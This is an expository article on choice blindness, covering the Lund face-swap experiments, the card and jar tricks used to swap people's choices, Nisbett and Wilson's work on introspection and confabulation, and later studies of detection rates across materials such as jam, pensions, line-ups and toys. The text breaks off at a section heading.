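# Choice blindness and what it shows about self-knowledge

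## Introspection, confabulation and the assumption under test

Choice blindness occurs when people accept, without objection, an option other than the one they chose. In a typical trial, a man looks at photographs of two women and points to the one he finds more attractive. The experimenter lays both photographs face down and appears to slide him the one he chose, but uses sleight of hand to give him the other. When the experimenter asks why he chose this woman, he says that she is radiant and that he likes her earrings, although the woman he pointed to wore none.

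*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reported the experiment that gave choice blindness its name, and Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* retold it. Participants who raise no objection may have missed the swap between the option they chose and the one they were shown, or they may have noticed it and kept quiet. Researchers disagree about how often each happens, so the name refers to the failure to object, whether or not the participant noticed the swap.

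### Comparing an outcome with an intention

The result surprises people because it conflicts with a common assumption in theories of decision-making. The assumption is that intentions and outcomes form a tight loop, in which a person decides, acts, compares the outcome with what they wanted, and corrects course if the two differ. Johansson and colleagues give the example of someone who reaches for a bottle of beer. That person very seldom ends up holding a glass of milk, and the usual view is that they would notice at once if they did.

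Many theorists think people notice that an action has not gone as intended by means of a comparator. This brain process compares the feedback from an action, such as the sight and feel of a bottle in the hand, with a prediction of that feedback. The prediction comes from a forward model, which simulates the result of the movement before the hand moves. If the feedback matches the prediction, the action continues to its end. A mismatch produces an error signal, which can halt the action or prompt a correction, and also helps the person learn to act differently next time.

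Forward models make most sense for bodily movement, and they may not have been meant to cover a preference for a face. Johansson (2006) addresses this objection in his doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness*, using a model that Brown and Pluck published in 2000. The model starts with a prior intention and a representation of the goal, and a comparator then checks the result of the action against that representation. Brown and Pluck wanted it to cover everything from the movement of a single joint to long-term aims such as success in a job. Choosing between two photographs falls well within that range, so the comparator should have detected the wrong photograph.

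An accepted swap does not refute the comparator idea outright. To report a mismatch, the participant has to store the chosen face in enough detail to tell it from the other, remember it until the card arrives, compare it with the card, and then speak up. A failure at any of these steps would leave the swap unreported. Johansson also considers that the participant's goal might be no richer than a movement, such as reaching for and picking up the picture on the right. A comparator that checked only the movement would detect no mismatch, because the participant did pick up the picture on the right. He leans towards a more radical reading, that there may be no well-specified intention of the everyday kind for the outcome to contradict, but concedes that his experiments cannot settle the point. The 2005 paper is more cautious and draws no conclusion about mechanism.

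### Change blindness

One plausible contributor to choice blindness is how little people retain of what they have just looked at. Change blindness is the failure to notice large changes in a scene. In a common form of the experiment, a picture vanishes for a moment and comes back with an object missing or altered, and many viewers see no difference. A change in plain view creates a flicker of motion that draws the eye, but the interruption hides that motion.

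Johansson and colleagues present choice blindness as an extension of change blindness, and they classify their own task in the same terms. Detection is incidental, meaning that nobody tells participants to look for changes. The change happens only once, whereas some experiments repeat it until the viewer notices, and it happens while the picture is out of sight. These conditions make the swaps harder to notice, and the researchers say they had no doubt that most participants would have spotted them immediately if told to look for them. They wanted to study a choice made in the relaxed state in which people make most of their choices, with no reason to suspect a trick.

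Still, missing a swapped choice goes further than missing a change in a scene. A viewer has no particular reason to remember the colour of a parked car in a street photograph, whereas the participant in a choice experiment has inspected both options, compared them and chosen one. Participants who accept the wrong photograph also go on to give reasons for having chosen it, and change blindness does not explain where those reasons come from.

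### Explaining a choice from a shared theory

The Lund researchers drew on an older dispute about introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three conditions that most philosophers accept: introspection yields judgements about the mind, only about one's own mind, and only about what is going on in it now or was going on a moment ago. Introspection must also be a way of finding out that is not available to an observer. A man who learns that he is angry by seeing his face in a mirror has not introspected, because anyone else in the room could have found out the same way.

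Early psychologists relied on introspection as their main method, but it collapsed in the 1920s because of disputes in which each side could appeal only to its own inner observations. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, recounts this history and treats *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) as a renewed expression of the same distrust. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices, even though they answer questions about them fluently.

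Nisbett and Wilson found their best-known evidence by accident. They had set up what looked like a consumer survey in a shop, hoping to show that the smell of garments affects how people rate them. The smell had no effect, but people's ratings varied with the garments' position. In one version, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people preferred the right-most to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for reasons, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance. In a larger version, 378 people judging four different nightgowns also tended to prefer those at the right-hand end of the table. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers look from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen everything.

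Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they made it. They base this judgment on theories of cause and effect that they share with the rest of their culture. On this account, people would cite good knitting as their reason for liking a pair of stockings, rather than its position at the right-hand end of a table, because position is not a plausible reason for liking stockings.

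If the proposal is right, outsiders who never made the choice should give the same explanations as participants, because both use the same theories. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a job application. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for work at a crisis centre, and the experimenters varied five facts about her, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The participants then rated the woman and said how much each fact had influenced their ratings. A separate group of observers, who never saw the file, estimated how facts of that sort would influence such ratings.

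Participants and observers agreed closely. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, the correlation between their answers was .99 for judgements of intelligence, .89 for liking, .84 for how sympathetic the woman would be and .77 for how flexible. Participants' reports of what had influenced their intelligence ratings correlated .94 with the true influences, but the observers did just as well, at .98. For the other three judgements, the participants' reports bore almost no relation to the truth (−.31, .14 and .11), and the observers were no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation is a sign of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

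Nisbett and Wilson's paper drew heavy criticism. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, Adair and Spinner (1981) called its review of earlier research selective and argued that participants may have been responding to what the situation seemed to demand of them. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that some shoppers might have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish. They also said they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people proved no better than the participants' reports.

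A newer objection comes from *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical re-examination of the stocking case. It holds that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. The distinction has some force. Suppose the last pair a shopper handled looked better made to her because it came last. Her statement that she chose it for its quality would then be wrong about the stockings, which were all alike, but a fair description of her thinking. She would be unaware only of what had made the pair look better.

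### From a group to a single report

The stocking study has a further limitation that more careful questioning would not remove. It shows that position influenced the group's choices, but not which shoppers it influenced. If position had made no difference, about 13 of the 52 people would still have picked the right-most pair, so any given shopper who picked it and denied that position mattered might have been right.

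Another study by Nisbett and Wilson quantifies the problem. Students memorised word pairs, some designed to prompt a particular answer later. "Ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make "Tide" more likely when the students had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the rate of target answers rose from 10% to 20%. So about half the students who gave a target answer after a cue would have given it anyway, and a student who explained that his mother used Tide could belong to either half. Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate, by subtraction, how many students each cue had influenced. They then divided the number who reported an influence by that estimate. The ratio ranged from 0 for some words to 244% for others, so in some cases far more students claimed an influence than can have felt one.

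Johansson counts this reliance on group averages among the main weaknesses that choice blindness was meant to repair. When an experimenter swaps a photograph, the experimenter knows which face the participant pointed to and that the participant is now holding the other one. A single report can then be enough to show that an explanation is wrong. If the explanation mentions a feature that only the second face has, as with the earrings, it cannot describe what attracted the participant to the first.

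The speed of the procedure also helps. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon were among those who replied to Nisbett and Wilson, and Von Eckhardt (2017), in *Introspection, psychology of*, credits them with a model of when reports on one's own thinking are reliable. Ericsson later wrote that people can recall their thoughts accurately if the task took less than five to ten seconds and they are asked immediately afterwards. Choosing a face usually meets that standard. Johansson considers this an improvement on the older studies, in which he says participants often answered minutes or hours later, though Nisbett and Wilson themselves describe almost all of their questioning as immediate.

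An explanation like the one about the earrings is an example of confabulation, which means sincerely giving an explanation without knowing that it is not based on what actually happened. The sincerity distinguishes it from lying. A confabulated explanation can be true, because a person who reasons from a general theory of why people like things will sometimes name the real cause. It is still a confabulation because the person would have given the same explanation whether or not it was true.

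### Four things a person might know

The swap shows that a stated reason did not produce the original choice, but it does not show what did. There are four separate things a participant might know: which option they chose, what they now prefer, what caused the choice, and what they think justifies it.

Nisbett and Wilson denied people privileged knowledge of only one of these, the cause. They accepted that people know many facts about their own past and what they are attending to, and that they know their own feelings, evaluations and plans better than any observer does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes these limits to their claim. Nisbett and Wilson made sure that participants in their own studies were fully aware of what they had chosen; the shoppers, for example, knew which stockings they had picked. Participants who accept a swap seem to lack knowledge that Nisbett and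 Wilson never questioned, that of which option they chose a few seconds ago. But if they noticed the swap and said nothing, they had that knowledge all along.

The earrings did not cause the man with the photograph to point at a woman who wore none. But he may well like the face he is now looking at, in which case his remark honestly reports a present preference. He may also regard attractive earrings as a perfectly good reason to prefer one photograph to another, and the trick does not show that he is mistaken about that. The experimenter's question, "Why did you choose her?", can be a request for the history of the choice or for a defence of it. Johansson suggested future research on whether people would answer differently if the experimenter asked how they had arrived at the decision.

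## How a choice is secretly swapped: the face experiment of 2005

The face experiment took place at a desk in a brightly lit office, where the participant could watch the experimenter's hands from close range. Johansson and colleagues therefore worked out a card trick with Peter Rosengren, a Swedish close-up magician, to pass the participant the wrong photograph unnoticed.

### The double-card trick

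On an ordinary trial, the experimenter holds one photograph in each hand and the participant points to one. The experimenter then lays both face down and slides the chosen one across. Participants have to explain their choice on only some trials.

On a swapped trial, the experimenter holds two cards in each hand. The front cards show two different women, and each has a photograph of the other woman hidden behind it, so the trick works whichever face the participant prefers.

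Suppose the participant points to the first woman. The experimenter tips the cards face down, which puts the front card at the bottom and the hidden card on top, and slides only the top card across the desk. The back of the card left behind is the same black material as the desk cover, so the card is very hard to see. Johansson explains that magicians call this technique black art and use it on stage to hide the ropes that hold up a floating assistant. The technique was not enough on its own in a bright office, so the experimenter covers the leftover card with a sleeve and uses the sleeve to rake it back into a hidden compartment at the end of the table. By then the participant is looking at the second woman, and the photograph has been out of sight for about two seconds.

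Johansson points out that a stage magician, unlike the researchers, wants the audience to notice the change. In a card trick, the magician makes sure the audience remembers the chosen card, because otherwise nobody would realise that anything magical had happened. The Lund researchers did not help their participants remember the face they had chosen.

Two of the 120 participants saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly, so the researchers left them out of the analysis. The other 118 had three swaps each, for a total of 354 swapped trials.

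### The faces and the time limits

The participants were students and non-students with an average age of 26, and 70 of them were women. The researchers told them that the study was about choice and facial attractiveness. Each person judged 15 pairs of faces. The swaps came at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs for everyone, so each person had six ordinary trials before the first swap. The experimenter asked for reasons on all three swapped trials and on three ordinary ones. Participants knew that they would have to explain some of their choices but not which, so being asked did not mark a trial as unusual.

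The researchers gave some people two seconds to choose, some five, and others as long as they liked. Most people in the two-second groups said afterwards that they had had enough time. These groups also divided their choices between the faces in much the same way as people with unlimited time.

The researchers also varied how alike the faces were. They took black-and-white photographs from a database at Stirling and paired them so that the two women roughly matched in attractiveness, head position and background. Fifteen other people rated the similarity of each pair on a scale from 1 (very dissimilar) to 10 (very similar). The researchers used these ratings to pick two sets of three pairs, a high-similarity set with an average of 5.7 and a low-similarity set with an average of 3.4. Each participant had swaps in only one set, and the other set supplied the trials without swaps on which the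 experimenter asked for reasons.

### What counted as noticing

Johansson and colleagues counted a swap as concurrently detected if the participant gave any sign during the trial that something had gone wrong with the choice, such as remarking that the faces had changed places. The participant did not have to work out what had happened.

People who had not reported a swap during the trials had further chances to do so in an interview after the last one. The experimenter asked first what they thought of the experiment, then whether they had found anything odd about it, and then whether they had noticed anything strange about the pictures. If they still raised no suspicion, the experimenter described a supposedly hypothetical experiment in which researchers secretly switched the chosen faces, and asked whether they would notice. Finally, the experimenter revealed that they had just taken part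 in that experiment and asked whether they had noticed anything like a switch.

A participant who answered no to this last question counted as having noticed nothing. Everyone else looked through the photographs they had supposedly chosen and pointed out the ones they suspected. If they picked out only swapped photographs, the researchers scored those trials as retrospective detections. If they also picked out photographs that had not been swapped, the researchers scored the swapped trials they had identified as possible retrospective detections.

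These rules could count too many detections, because someone who suspected half the pile would pick a swapped photograph or two by luck. The researchers accepted this to make up for people who might have been reluctant to speak. The rules could also miss some detections, because the retrospective count left out anyone who remembered that something had felt wrong but could not say which photograph it concerned, and anyone who had noticed a swap but still answered no at the end.

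### How many swaps people detected

Participants detected 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13%, during the trials. Even those who had unlimited time and saw dissimilar faces caught no more than 27% during the trials. Adding the interview detections, including the doubtful ones, raises the overall figure to at most 26%.

A rate of 26% would be about 92 swaps, so roughly half the detections came from the interview. All but one of these came after the researchers moved from asking whether anything seemed odd to more pointed questions. Interview detections are weaker evidence than remarks made on the spot, because a person who has just learned about the trick may recall a real moment of doubt or falsely remember one.

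People with unlimited time detected more swaps than people with a time limit (p = 0.03, meaning a difference this large would occur by chance about three times in a hundred if time had no effect). This is modest evidence, since the researchers also tested for effects of similarity, sex and age. It is also unclear what the extra time did, because people with five seconds did no better than people with two.

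Neither the similarity of the faces nor the participant's age or sex affected detection. Johansson and colleagues take the similarity result as a sign that choice blindness is robust, since the women in the low-similarity pairs looked very little like each other. But the test was narrow, because it compared three pairs with three others, and the two sets' average similarity ratings were only 2.3 points apart on a ten-point scale. Johansson says that nobody yet knew how different two pictures could be before everyone noticed, and he doubts that anyone could swap Marilyn Monroe for Marilyn Manson unnoticed.

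The group later repeated the card trick with 80 new participants, different faces and a fixed limit of four seconds. Participants detected 27.5% of the swaps.

### Correcting for earlier detections

Johansson and colleagues thought even 26% was too high for people who suspected nothing. Someone who catches one swap is likely to watch for others, so their later trials no longer measure what an unsuspecting person notices. The researchers therefore reran the analysis without the trials that followed each participant's first detection.

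Suppose ten people get three swaps each. Two detect all three, one detects only the last, and seven detect none. That makes 7 detections in 30 trials, a raw rate of 23%. The correction removes each person's swapped trials after their first detection, so the two people who detected everything keep one trial each and the other eight keep all three. This leaves 3 detections in 26 trials, or 12%, about half the raw rate, although the same three people noticed something.

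In the real experiment the corrected rate was also clearly lower than the raw one (p = 0.0017). The comparisons between time limits and between sets of faces gave the same results with either rate.

The correction can lower the rate even if nobody becomes suspicious. If ten people each saw three swaps, and two of them caught every swap while the other eight caught none, the raw rate would be 6 out of 30, or 20%, which is an accurate average for the group. The corrected rate would be 2 out of 26, or 8%, because the correction discards four of the two observant people's six trials and none of the others'. A cleaner measure would be the share of people who catch their first swap, because no earlier detection could have put them on guard and each person counts once.

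Detections cluster in the same people. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants each had three swaps among pairs of neutral faces and detected about 34% of the swaps. Twenty-seven people detected none and eight detected all three. If every swap had the same 34% chance of detection, regardless of the participant or any earlier swaps, only about 17 people would have missed all three and about two would have detected them all. It is unclear from these counts whether a first detection made people suspicious or whether some people were more observant from the start.

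Because of this clustering, the share of swaps that people detect can be much smaller than the share of people who detect one. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised version run in Singapore, participants reported 27 of 160 swaps at the time, or 16.9%, close to the 13% from Lund. But those reports came from 12 of the 32 participants, more than a third. None of them complained about an ordinary trial. When the researchers asked afterwards about problems in general, another 12 people mentioned the swaps, whereas the similar question in Lund would have produced one retrospective detection.

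### The earlier computer versions

Before they used cards, the Lund researchers tried the idea on a computer. The participant clicked an icon on the left of the screen, and two pictures appeared on the right, one above the other. After a second and a half, a sound signalled the participant to choose. The participant moved the cursor to the preferred picture, passing through a small coloured square that was red for the upper picture and blue for the lower.

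When the cursor reached the square, the whole screen flashed in the same colour for a twentieth of a second. The researchers told participants that the squares and flashes would help them keep pace. On swapped trials, these cues also hid the two pictures changing places. The participant carried on towards the same spot and arrived at the other picture.

The supplement to the 2005 paper describes the first three experiments in the table. Johansson's thesis reports the abstract-pattern experiment again and adds two more with faces. All the rates include detections made both during the trials and in the interview.

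| What people chose between | People | Swaps each | Detected | Detected, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | 20 | 3 | 19% | – |
| Women's faces, giving reasons | 22 | 5 | 32% | 20% |
| Men's faces, giving reasons, with eye tracking | 18 | 5 | 37% | 29% |
| Women's faces, without giving reasons | 20 | 3 | 12% | – |
| Women's faces, rating both faces after choosing | 20 | 3 | 39% | – |

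These were small experiments, and a few observant people could shift any of the rates by several points. Still, most swaps went unreported in all five, so the result does not depend on card handling. The eye tracker also rules out the explanation that people had stopped looking, because participants looked at the pictures both before they chose and while they explained the choice.

The jump from 12% to 39% in the last two rows is harder to interpret. In the version with the higher rate, the chosen face stayed on the screen until the participant had rated its attractiveness, and then the participant rated the rejected face too. People in the other version may not have looked properly at the picture after the swap. Johansson thinks it more likely that seeing both faces again, one after the other, made it easier to compare them and notice the swap.

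### Why the researchers waited for people to speak

The 13% figure counts only the swaps that people remarked on without prompting. Johansson and colleagues could have used a forced-choice test instead, asking participants after each trial whether this was the face they had picked and requiring a yes or no. Many researchers who study unconscious learning would prefer such a test. They hold that experimenters should use the most sensitive available measure of conscious knowledge, because a less sensitive one can make people look unaware of things they would have reported if asked.

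The Lund researchers agreed that a forced-choice test would probably have produced more detections. They decided against it because they were studying everyday choices, made without suspicion, and people in ordinary conversation are very rarely tested after each thing they do. They argued that being unaware of something in that relaxed state differs from being unaware of it under the most searching questions an experimenter can devise.

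There is a good case for this, since repeatedly asking people whether they are holding the right photograph would suggest that it might be the wrong one. But it means the 13% does not measure how well people can tell two faces apart, because, as the researchers conceded, most participants would have caught the swaps if told to look for them. The figure also depends on how willing people are to interrupt. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

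### How sure people are that they would notice

In response to the interview's hypothetical question, 84% of the participants who had noticed none of their three swaps said that they would notice if someone switched the faces in an experiment like this one. In the computer versions the figure was about 87%. Johansson and colleagues call this overconfidence "choice blindness blindness", after a similar finding about change blindness, where people also overestimate how many changes they would see.

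Many participants were surprised when they learned what had happened, and some did not believe it. An architecture student who had judged abstract patterns had firm views on symmetry and on which colours go together. When the researchers told her about the swaps, she refused to accept that they had happened.

The 84% figure may exaggerate how badly people misjudge themselves. To answer the question, participants had to imagine an experiment in which somebody switches the faces, and it is hard to imagine that without also imagining that you are watching for the switch. Someone watching for it probably would notice. The participants' mistake was about how likely they were to notice when they had no reason to look, as in the experiment they had just finished.

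Johansson also uses this result to argue that participants who reported no swap were not hiding that they had noticed one. He writes that it would be very odd for people to claim confidently that they would notice a switch, then fake surprise and lie about having seen one. In *Why did I do that?*, Jarrett (2005) reports that Johansson told him the interviews showed that participants had not simply been afraid to speak up. The confident answers barely support this argument, because someone who had noticed a swap and kept quiet could honestly say that they would notice one. The argument depends instead on the surprise being genuine and on participants answering the last question truthfully. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) has since presented evidence from behaviour and pupil size of covert detection, in which a person notices the swap without saying so.

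## When people notice the swap: materials, confidence and stakes

Researchers have tested whether choice blindness extends beyond photographs of strangers' faces, which are hard to describe and easy to forget. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, tested shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea. Other researchers have since swapped voices, objects that people felt by hand, pension funds, suspects in line-ups, toys and chocolates. People notice between a tenth of the swaps and nearly all of them, depending on the material and the way of counting.

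### Jam and tea in a supermarket

The researchers set up a tasting stand in a supermarket in Lund and posed as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea. They recruited 180 passers-by aged 16 to 80 and excluded three because of recording problems. Each shopper compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, without seeing the labels. For each shopper, the researchers swapped either the jams or the teas.

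The researchers made each trick jar by gluing two small containers together bottom to bottom, each with its own screw-on lid, and wrapping paper round the join to make them look like one ordinary jar. On a swapped trial, one jar might have cinnamon-apple jam at the top and grapefruit jam at the bottom, and the other jar the reverse. The shopper tasted the first jam and rated it out of ten. While one experimenter asked for the rating, the other screwed the lid back on and turned the jar upside down on its way back to the table. They did the same with the second jar. The shopper then said which jam was better, tasted again from that jar, which now had the other jam at the top, and explained the choice.

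To choose the flavours, the researchers had other people rate pairs for similarity out of ten, as they had done with the faces. In pilot tests very few people noticed swaps within the most similar pairs, so the main study used one moderately similar pair and the two least similar pairs of each product. The jams were blackcurrant and blueberry (rated 5.1), ginger and lime (4.1), and cinnamon-apple and grapefruit (4.0). The teas were apple pie with honey (4.7), caramel-and-cream with cinnamon (3.6), and mango with Pernod, which smells of aniseed (3.25).

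Shoppers objected at once to 14.4% of the jam swaps and 13.8% of the tea swaps. In another 6% to 7% of cases, they said at the end that they had noticed, sometimes only after the researchers revealed the trick. In a further 12% or so, they remarked that the sample seemed different the second time, perhaps stronger or sweeter, without realising that it was another product. Hall and colleagues counted all three as detections, which gives totals of 33.3% for jam and 32.2% for tea. Even with cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or mango and Pernod tea, shoppers objected at once to no more than a fifth of the swaps and detected less than half in any of the three ways.

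Counting remarks about sweetness as detections is generous, because someone who finds the jam sweeter this time has not noticed that it is the wrong jam. Without those remarks, the total detection rate is about 21%. Nobody had more than one swap, so these figures, unlike those from the face experiment, need no correction for earlier detections.

The researchers doubt that the shoppers were simply unable to tell the samples apart, because people who missed a swap rated the two samples as easy to distinguish, and their ratings did not differ reliably from those on ordinary trials. The averages were 7.3 out of ten for jam and 8.0 for tea. But these ratings measure only how easy people thought it was to tell the samples apart. Nobody had to show that they could pick out their chosen jam from the pair by taste alone.

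### Pension funds and suspects

McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, asked people to choose a pension, which matters more to most people than a jar of jam. Their 98 participants, mostly in their twenties, read the brochures of fictional pension companies and built a portfolio from each, choosing three to six funds and dividing an imaginary contribution between them. They handed in a sheet with their choices, saw the portfolio on a screen about five seconds later, and explained each fund. In the second of the five portfolios, an experimenter replaced one fund with a similar one. In the fourth, the replacement was much more or much less risky than the original.

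Twenty-four people (24.5%) detected the first swap. The researchers ended the experiment for anyone who detected a swap, so only 74 people received the second one, and 25 of them (33.8%) detected it. McLaughlin and Somerville also give an upper figure of 50%, assuming that everyone who detected the first swap would have detected the second. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

Witnesses to a crime make choices with far more serious consequences. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, 2018) showed 119 students four short films of minor offences. After each film, the students tried to pick out the perpetrator from six photographs, or said that the perpetrator was not among them. Two days later they returned, imagined they were in court, and wrote down their reasons for each decision. For two of the four perpetrators,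 the experimenters misrepresented the students' original decisions.

The students objected at once to 18.9% of these swaps. After a questionnaire that mentioned the possibility of swaps, the total rose to 60.9%. An earlier experiment with the same films and delay produced almost the same total, although its participants raised more of their objections at once.

Sagana and colleagues mainly tested whether a warning would help people notice the swap. One group read a warning that procedural errors can occur in eyewitness identification, then explained their decisions. A second group read the same warning only after explaining all four decisions. A third group, also warned afterwards, read how an error could put the wrong person on trial. The fourth group had no warning. None of the warnings reliably raised total detection above the unwarned group's level.

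The early warning may have led people to speak up sooner. The published odds imply that students who read it objected at once to about 31% of the swaps, compared with 14% to 19% in the other groups. The difference was statistically reliable against each of the two groups that read a warning later, but not against the group that never read one. None of these three groups had read a warning when they explained their decisions, so the lack of a reliable difference from one of them weakens the evidence for earlier detection.

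### Children and adolescents

Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, expected people to detect more swaps when a choice affected them personally. They tested 87 German pupils aged 11 to 16, who chose between pictures of objects such as classroom chairs, T-shirts and vending machines. Some pupils heard that their headmaster would use the answers to decide on changes at the school. The others chose between the same objects without any link to their school.

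The computer swapped one of the pupils' choices, the chairs. About 10% of the pupils mentioned the swap when they wrote down their reasons, and it made no difference whether they thought the chairs were meant for their school. After the researchers suggested in a questionnaire that they had altered some people's choices, about 56% correctly identified the chairs as the swapped choice.

Younger children were much better at noticing the swap when it happened. In the second experiment, 117 children aged seven to ten chose between plastic toys, such as a lion and a tiger or grapes and a watermelon. The experimenter put both toys back into a box, switched them inside and took out the wrong one. The children objected to about 54% of these swaps. At the end, each child also received as a present the eraser they had turned down at the start, and about half of them pointed this out.

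Sauerland and colleagues had expected children to detect fewer swaps than adults, since children are more easily swayed by others and less sure where their memories come from. When the experimenter asked at the end whether she had made any mistakes, nine- and ten-year-olds did somewhat better than younger children, identifying about 65% of the toy swaps compared with about 54%. But the toys probably explain more of the difference from adults than age does. They were solid objects with familiar names, and the experimenters said the children were excited to choose between them.

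*Can chocolate cure blindness?* (Somerville and McGowan, 2016) provides a better comparison because the children tested with different materials were the same ages. Children aged 8 to 12 showed choice blindness for women's faces, as adults do. When the choice was between chocolates, only 10% to 20% of the children failed to notice the swap.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

The table gives the share of swaps that people detected. Some totals combine figures that the researchers reported separately.

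| Study | What people chose between | People | Swaps each | Detected at the time | Detected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Women's faces | 118 | 3 | 13% | up to 26% |
| Hall and colleagues | Jam or tea | 177 | 1 | 14% | 33% |
| McLaughlin and Somerville | Pension funds | 98 | 1 or 2 | 25% | 28% |
| Sagana and colleagues | Suspects in line-ups | 119 | 2 | 19% | 61% |
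| Sauerland and colleagues | School chairs, ages 11–16 | 87 | 1 | 10% | 56% |
| Sauerland and colleagues | Plastic toys, ages 7–10 | 117 | 2 | 54% | 59% |
| *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* | Sad faces; neutral faces | 60 | 3 of each | 16%; 28% | 18%; 34% |
| *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* | Happy faces; neutral faces | 60 | 3 of each | 23%; 27% | 27%; 32% |
| Marchant and colleagues | Women's faces, on a computer | 77 | 3 | 20% | – |
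| *Restoring sight in choice blindness* | Colour photographs | 41 | 8 | 56% | 92% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness* | Women's faces | 23 | 8 | 60% | 72% |

The figures in the last column measure different things. The supermarket total includes remarks about a changed taste. The totals for line-ups and school chairs come from questionnaires that told people some participants had received altered choices. For the colour photographs, the researchers explained the swaps, showed people every pair again and asked them to mark the swapped ones. People can identify more swaps when they get more help, but they may also be guessing or working out afterwards what must have happened.

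Detection at the time is easier to compare, though the studies differed in how easy it was to object and in how many swaps they made. Marchant and colleagues put a button marked "I chose the other card" on the screen every time they asked for a reason. The German pupils had to write their objection down, and the shoppers had to interrupt a stranger who was offering them free samples.

### How different the options are

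The 2005 face experiment found no effect of similarity on detection, but shoppers in Lund detected more swaps in the least similar pair of each product than in the most similar. A wider range of similarity cannot explain this, because the most and least similar jam pairs were only 1.1 points apart in similarity, less than half the gap between the two sets of faces. One possible explanation from Hall and colleagues is that some flavours are easier to name. A shopper who has thought "grapefruit" can compare the next spoonful with that word, but there is no such word for an unfamiliar face.

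Other results are inconclusive. The study of pupils choosing chairs found no effect of similarity on detection, although the similar chairs scored 8.1 for similarity and the dissimilar ones 4.1. Only about nine pupils objected at the time, too few to reveal a moderate effect, but many more identified the swap afterwards, and similarity made no reliable difference to that number either. In the pension study, the very different fund always came second, so its position could explain its higher detection rate.

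In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, researchers at Tübingen defined similarity differently, by how close two options were in ratings of beauty or attractiveness. People reported fewer swaps when two faces had close ratings than when the ratings were further apart, but with colour photographs the closeness of the ratings made no difference. Two photographs can get the same score for beauty and still look quite different, so the photograph result is weak evidence about visual similarity. The paper also cites experiments with voices and with objects explored by touch, in which people reported more swaps when the options were easier to tell apart.

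The clearest effect on detection appears when a swap changes the kind of answer. For example, a witness may say the culprit is not in the line-up and then be shown a photograph of the person they supposedly identified. Sagana and colleagues describe an earlier field study in which only 12% to 18% missed this kind of swap, whereas 71% to 82% missed a swap of one face for another. In their own study, the odds of detecting it were about 1.9 times as high as for a face-for-face swap. They suggest the gap was smaller because two days had passed instead of a few minutes.

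People's answers about their own rule-breaking show a similar pattern. In a 2013 study, researchers altered what people had written about how often they had done things like stealing a bicycle. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, participants detected almost all the changes. Sagana and colleagues report that people were better at noticing when "never" became "three times" than when three times became six. Some changes went unnoticed, since Sauerland and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that people can be blind to them. But someone who has never stolen a bicycle can see that the altered answer is wrong without remembering what they wrote.

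### How closely people look

People may also miss a swap because they never looked closely at what they chose. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, students detected 17.8% of swaps between sad faces, about half the rate for neutral ones. A second group detected swaps at about the same rate for happy and neutral faces. Other people rated the sad pairs as no more alike than the neutral pairs, so similarity does not explain the difference.

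The researchers suggest that people pay less attention to the details of unattractive faces. Other raters gave the sad faces 2.3 out of nine for attractiveness and the neutral ones 4.3. On swapped trials, the students also mentioned fewer facial features when the faces were sad, and those with a larger drop in features mentioned tended to have a larger drop in detection. But that analysis was exploratory and included explanations from students who had caught the swap. They may have mentioned the eyes or nose to explain how they knew the face was wrong, so the extra detail could be a result of detection. The finding also rests on only three swapped pairs for each expression.

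Detection also tends to rise with the time spent on a decision. In the pension study, it rose by four percentage points with each extra minute spent on a portfolio and fell by six with each extra fund in it. People who take longer may also be more careful in general, so the link with time does not show that slowing someone down would help. The 2005 face experiment, which controlled the time, gave modest evidence that having longer helps.

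### Confidence and strength of preference

In both Tübingen experiments, people rated their confidence a few seconds before the photograph came back. Each extra point on the nine-point scale raised the odds of reporting a swap by about 48% for colour photographs and 73% for faces. Confidence had a weaker link, or none, to whether people identified the swapped pairs afterwards. It may therefore affect whether people report a swap at the time more than whether they notice it.

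Among the eyewitnesses, confidence made no difference to whether they noticed the swap. They had given their confidence ratings two days before the swap, and the ratings concerned how well they remembered a person in a film. Someone can be sure of an identification and, two days later, only vaguely remember the photograph they chose.

Results are mixed on whether a strong preference helps people notice a swap. Shoppers who detected a jam swap had rated the two jams further apart than those who missed one, but there was no such difference for tea. Somerville and McGowan found that children who liked chocolate more were better at noticing swaps, while the strength of their preference for one chocolate over another did not matter. A child who loves chocolate may know two bars very well and still like them almost equally, which would fit the idea that knowing the options helps more than strongly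 preferring one of them.

Opinions may be different, because rejecting a view usually means holding an opposing one. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites studies in which people were more likely to notice changes to their answers when they had strong attitudes about the subject.

### Familiarity

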